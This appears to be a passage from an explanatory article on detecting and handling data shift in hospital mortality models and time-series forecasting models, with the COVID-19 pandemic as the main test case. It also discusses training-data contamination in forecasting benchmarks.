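The researchers found no significant shift when they compared all pandemic patients, as a single group, with earlier ones. The 14-day window did show shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Averaging probably hid these shifts in the larger comparison. If April were the only unusual month and accounted for a sixth of the pandemic patients, MMD² for the whole period would be 1/36 of its April value.

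The study does not show that software would have detected the change faster than staff. It gives no date for the first alarm and does not compare the alarms with anything doctors or nurses noticed. Staff at the University of Michigan had already switched off the sepsis alerts in the same month.

Some of the other shifts had nothing to do with disease outbreaks. At one hospital, the detector responded to changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests (blood tests for heart failure and clotting) doctors ordered. The model became less accurate for several groups of patients during these shifts. For people with respiratory diseases, AUROC fell by 0.12 and AUPR by 0.26. The detector found no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, perhaps because the new results had little effect on the predicted risks.

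### Updating the mortality model

In the second half of the experiment, each detected shift triggered an update that trained the network further on recent patients. The researchers simulated live use by replaying the records from 1 March 2019 to 31 August 2020 in order. They compared triggered updates with a locked model and with updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days.

Triggered updates gave better predictions than either alternative. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with a threshold of P = 0.01 and 1,000 hospital stays in each test. The 60-day window allowed for the delay before outcomes appear in the records.

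The paper reports that updating improved AUROC by 0.44 over the locked model during the pandemic, but this figure is almost certainly not a plain difference between two AUROCs. Even if the updated model had a perfect AUROC of 1, a difference that large would put the locked model at 0.56, close to guessing, yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. The study supports the conclusion that updating helped, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

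Even that conclusion is based on a short test, because the data end in August 2020, before the second wave. With 120 days between updates, the model could have been updated at most twice in the six months from March, which left little time to see how a model updated on first-wave patients would perform on later ones. The paper also doesn't describe a separate period for choosing the settings. If the researchers picked the best ones using the same 18 months on which they report results, the gain would probably be smaller in real use.

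An update can also damage a model. In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses what it learned from older data while it adjusts to new data. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) point out that this harms predictions for future patients who resemble the older ones in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of methods for detecting and correcting declines in model performance. The remedies they list include mixing old cases into the new training data, penalising large changes to the network and freezing its most important parts. In Toronto, longer training during updates led to forgetting and overfitting. In a related experiment, the more data from community hospitals the researchers used to adjust a model, the worse it did at academic hospitals.

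The Munich surgery study raised the possibility of refitting too early. A system that updates itself can also learn from the effects of its own warnings, a problem that replaying old records cannot reveal. If a warning leads doctors to save a patient, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived, and the next update lowers the predicted risk for similar patients. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the risks of continual updating. They also note that regulation does not clearly define which parts of a clinical model may change after authorisation.

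### Shifts without harm, and harm without shifts

Like any monitoring without outcomes, MMD cannot show whether a model has become less accurate. In the ageing population above, MMD² was 0.72 although every prediction was still correct. If the true risk for young people had tripled while the age mix stayed the same, MMD² would have been exactly 0, and comparing more patients would not have revealed the change.

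A detector that monitors only a model's predictions works best for what Guan and colleagues call label shift, where an outcome becomes more common but the people who have it look the same as before. In an outbreak of a familiar disease, for example, more patients have the typical symptoms, so more get high scores and the detector responds. Guan and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in a study of seven models for acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks became less and less accurate. The New York survival model had the same problem after treatment and immunity improved.

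Statistical significance is also a poor guide to importance. A fall in the share of young people from 80% to 78% would matter equally little whatever the sample size, but a test would probably miss it with 500 patients from each period and almost certainly detect it with 100,000 from each. Repeated testing adds false alarms. Testing every day with a threshold of P = 0.01 would produce about five or six alarms over the 550 days of the Toronto simulation even if nothing had changed.

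Whether a shift is harmful can depend on the measure. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC for patients aged 65 or over fell by 0.05. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but AUPR fell by 0.26. AUPR depends on how common deaths are, so a lower death rate may explain part of that fall.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, looked for a more general link between shifts in data and model accuracy. They used 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, so none of the patients were from the pandemic. They measured how much the records differed between each pair of years. They also trained a model on each year's records to predict hospital deaths and tested it on all the other years. In both analyses the years fell into two groups, before and after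 the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. Models performed best on years from the same side of the switch as their training data, even though the researchers had merged the old and new codes into common categories.

This is weaker evidence for an early-warning system than it appears. The data contain only one major break in 12 years, and any other change at about the same time would also have matched it. The hospital also disguised admission dates, so the researchers could date each admission only to within a year, which may have made the break look sharper. The method compares whole years, but in 2020 the patients changed within weeks.

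The analysis also used labelled data. The researchers could detect changes in the inputs without outcomes, but they needed to know who had died to detect changes in the link between inputs and deaths. They suggest combining both kinds of monitoring. A hospital could use the quick comparison of inputs as a prompt to investigate, then wait for the first outcomes before deciding whether to update the model.

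### Forecasting models that need no refitting

Shops and grid operators learn the true outcome within a day or so, so they need a model that adapts quickly more than they need a detector. Time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, have appeared since 2020 and might adapt quickly enough. They are large neural networks that developers train once on many series, such as sales, traffic and electricity demand. A user supplies the recent history of a new series, and the model forecasts its next values without refitting, which is known as zero-shot forecasting.

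Zero-shot forecasting models can be expected to handle a sudden change well for two reasons. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, notes that fitting a separate model is difficult when a series is short, and the relevant history is always short after a sudden change. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on choosing the size of cloud servers, argues that a zero-shot model has no fitted parameters that can become outdated, so it needs no trigger for retraining. But the model's weights are fixed and reflect how the series in its training data usually continued. The older part of the history it receives can also mislead it.

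*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with traditional statistical methods on 7,200 artificial series. Some series had a sudden jump, ten times the size of the usual noise, 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the traditional methods on these series, and its advantage grew with the size of the jump.

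The difference was clearer in the forecast ranges. An 80% range should contain the true value 80% of the time. After a jump, the traditional methods' ranges contained it 97% to nearly 100% of the time, because the jump led the methods to estimate that the series was very noisy. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained the true value 83% to 89% of the time. A grid operator using them would keep less unnecessary power in reserve.

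When the forecasts began, however, each method already had between about 7 and 60 values at the new level, which is closer to the situation a few weeks into a lockdown than on its first day. Ebrahim and colleagues placed the jump before the forecast period because no method can forecast a jump that has not happened yet.

Other tests show weaknesses after the change has begun. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on series that alternated between steady rises and steady falls at regular intervals. Both models continued the pattern when the switches came often, but TimesFM-2.5 began to lose it when each rise or fall lasted 25 steps, and Chronos-2 when each lasted 50. With a history of 200 steps, 50-step stretches include only three switches, so it is unclear whether the models struggled with the length of the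 stretches or the small number of examples.

The study also concludes that both models overestimate persistence, meaning how long a deviation lasts. After a temporary shock, such a model would take too long to forecast a return to normal. But the researchers measured persistence in the forecasts themselves. A good forecast averages over many possible futures, so it is smoother than the series it predicts, which may explain part of the apparent bias.

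Ebrahim and colleagues found another weakness when they forecast 48 steps ahead for a series that had grown and then levelled off at about 200. The series stayed level, but TimesFM-3 predicted a fall to 128 by the end, Chronos-2 to 146 and TimesFM-2.5 to 98. TimesFM-3's average error was more than seven times that of repeating the last value.

Such faults would affect many users at once. Jander and colleagues point out that when thousands of organisations download the same model, they all share flaws that would stay within one organisation if each built its own. The Bank of England had raised the same concern about banks that buy a model from the same supplier.

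### Economic data from New Zealand and the United States

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested pretrained models on the pandemic. The models forecast New Zealand's GDP growth one quarter ahead and were compared with ARIMA, a standard statistical method, and with the simple rule that next quarter's growth will equal this quarter's. The table gives errors for national GDP, scaled separately in each period so that an error of about 1 matches the simple rule's.

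| Method | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last quarter | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ARIMA | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| TimeGPT-1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 2.52 |
| Moirai (medium-sized version) | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Moirai, from the software company Salesforce, did far better than the simple rule in every period. TimeGPT-1, from the forecasting company Nixtla, was somewhat better during the pandemic and much worse afterwards, when its forecasts were too high. The scaled errors don't show how much harder the pandemic quarters were for every method. The average error of the largest version of Moirai rose from 0.15 percentage points in 2017–2019 to 2.54 in 2020–2022.

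With only 12 quarters in the pandemic period, even Moirai's lead over the simple rule fell just short of statistical significance. A more serious problem is that all these models came out after 2020, so their training data may have included the pandemic.

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the models on 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. ARIMA had the lowest average error, 0.540, against 0.607 for TimesFM-3, though the difference was not statistically significant. A few large errors raised TimesFM-3's average, in series where it projected a recent movement much too far, such as short-term interest rates, which had fallen in 2024.

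### Why 2020 is no longer a fair test

A model trained on the series used to test it may have partly memorized the answers. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a benchmark, reports that versions of Moirai trained on some of the test data usually scored better than versions that were not, especially on long forecasts. Removing the test series from the training data is not enough to prevent this for an event that affected the whole world at once.

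Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, demonstrated this with the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained two copies of a small neural network from scratch on 484 series, including seven stock indices from countries such as Germany, Japan and Brazil. One copy's stock data ended in December 2019 and the other's in December 2020. Both copies then forecast the American S&P 500 index, which was in neither training set, through the crash.

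Up to 1 May 2020, the copy trained on the crash in other indices had an average error of about 190 points, compared with about 217 for the other copy. After that date their errors were almost the same, at 108.3 and 108.7. The first copy had learned the shape of the crash from markets that fell at the same time. The 2020 stock prices that gave it this advantage made up only about 1,600 of its more than 205,000 training values.

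The experiment is small. The exposed copy did better in eight of ten runs, and a fair coin would give eight or more heads in ten flips about 5% of the time. Meyer and colleagues cite a stronger result from public transport in Madrid, where a model forecast metro use in 2024 without having seen any metro data. Its average error was 439 when its bus, road and train data stopped before the test period and 248 when they continued through it.

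TimesFM-3's training data include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023 and Google searches up to the end of 2022. Both would have changed abruptly in March 2020. If TimesFM-3 forecast electricity demand or grocery sales well for that month, nobody could tell whether it had adapted to a new kind of shock or was relying on patterns learned from 2020 data. Training on those data might help it forecast in another pandemic, but coping with a kind of shock missing from the training data is a different ability.

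Test data that pretrained models haven't already seen is hard to find. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never been used to train any of them. They propose testing only on values dated after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. Under that rule, researchers can test current models on new events or artificial series, but no longer on data from the spring of 2020.

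Artificial series are also an imperfect test, because developers train these models partly on artificial data that can include sudden jumps. A fair test on 2020 would need a large model trained only on data from before the pandemic, as Meyer and colleagues did on a small scale.
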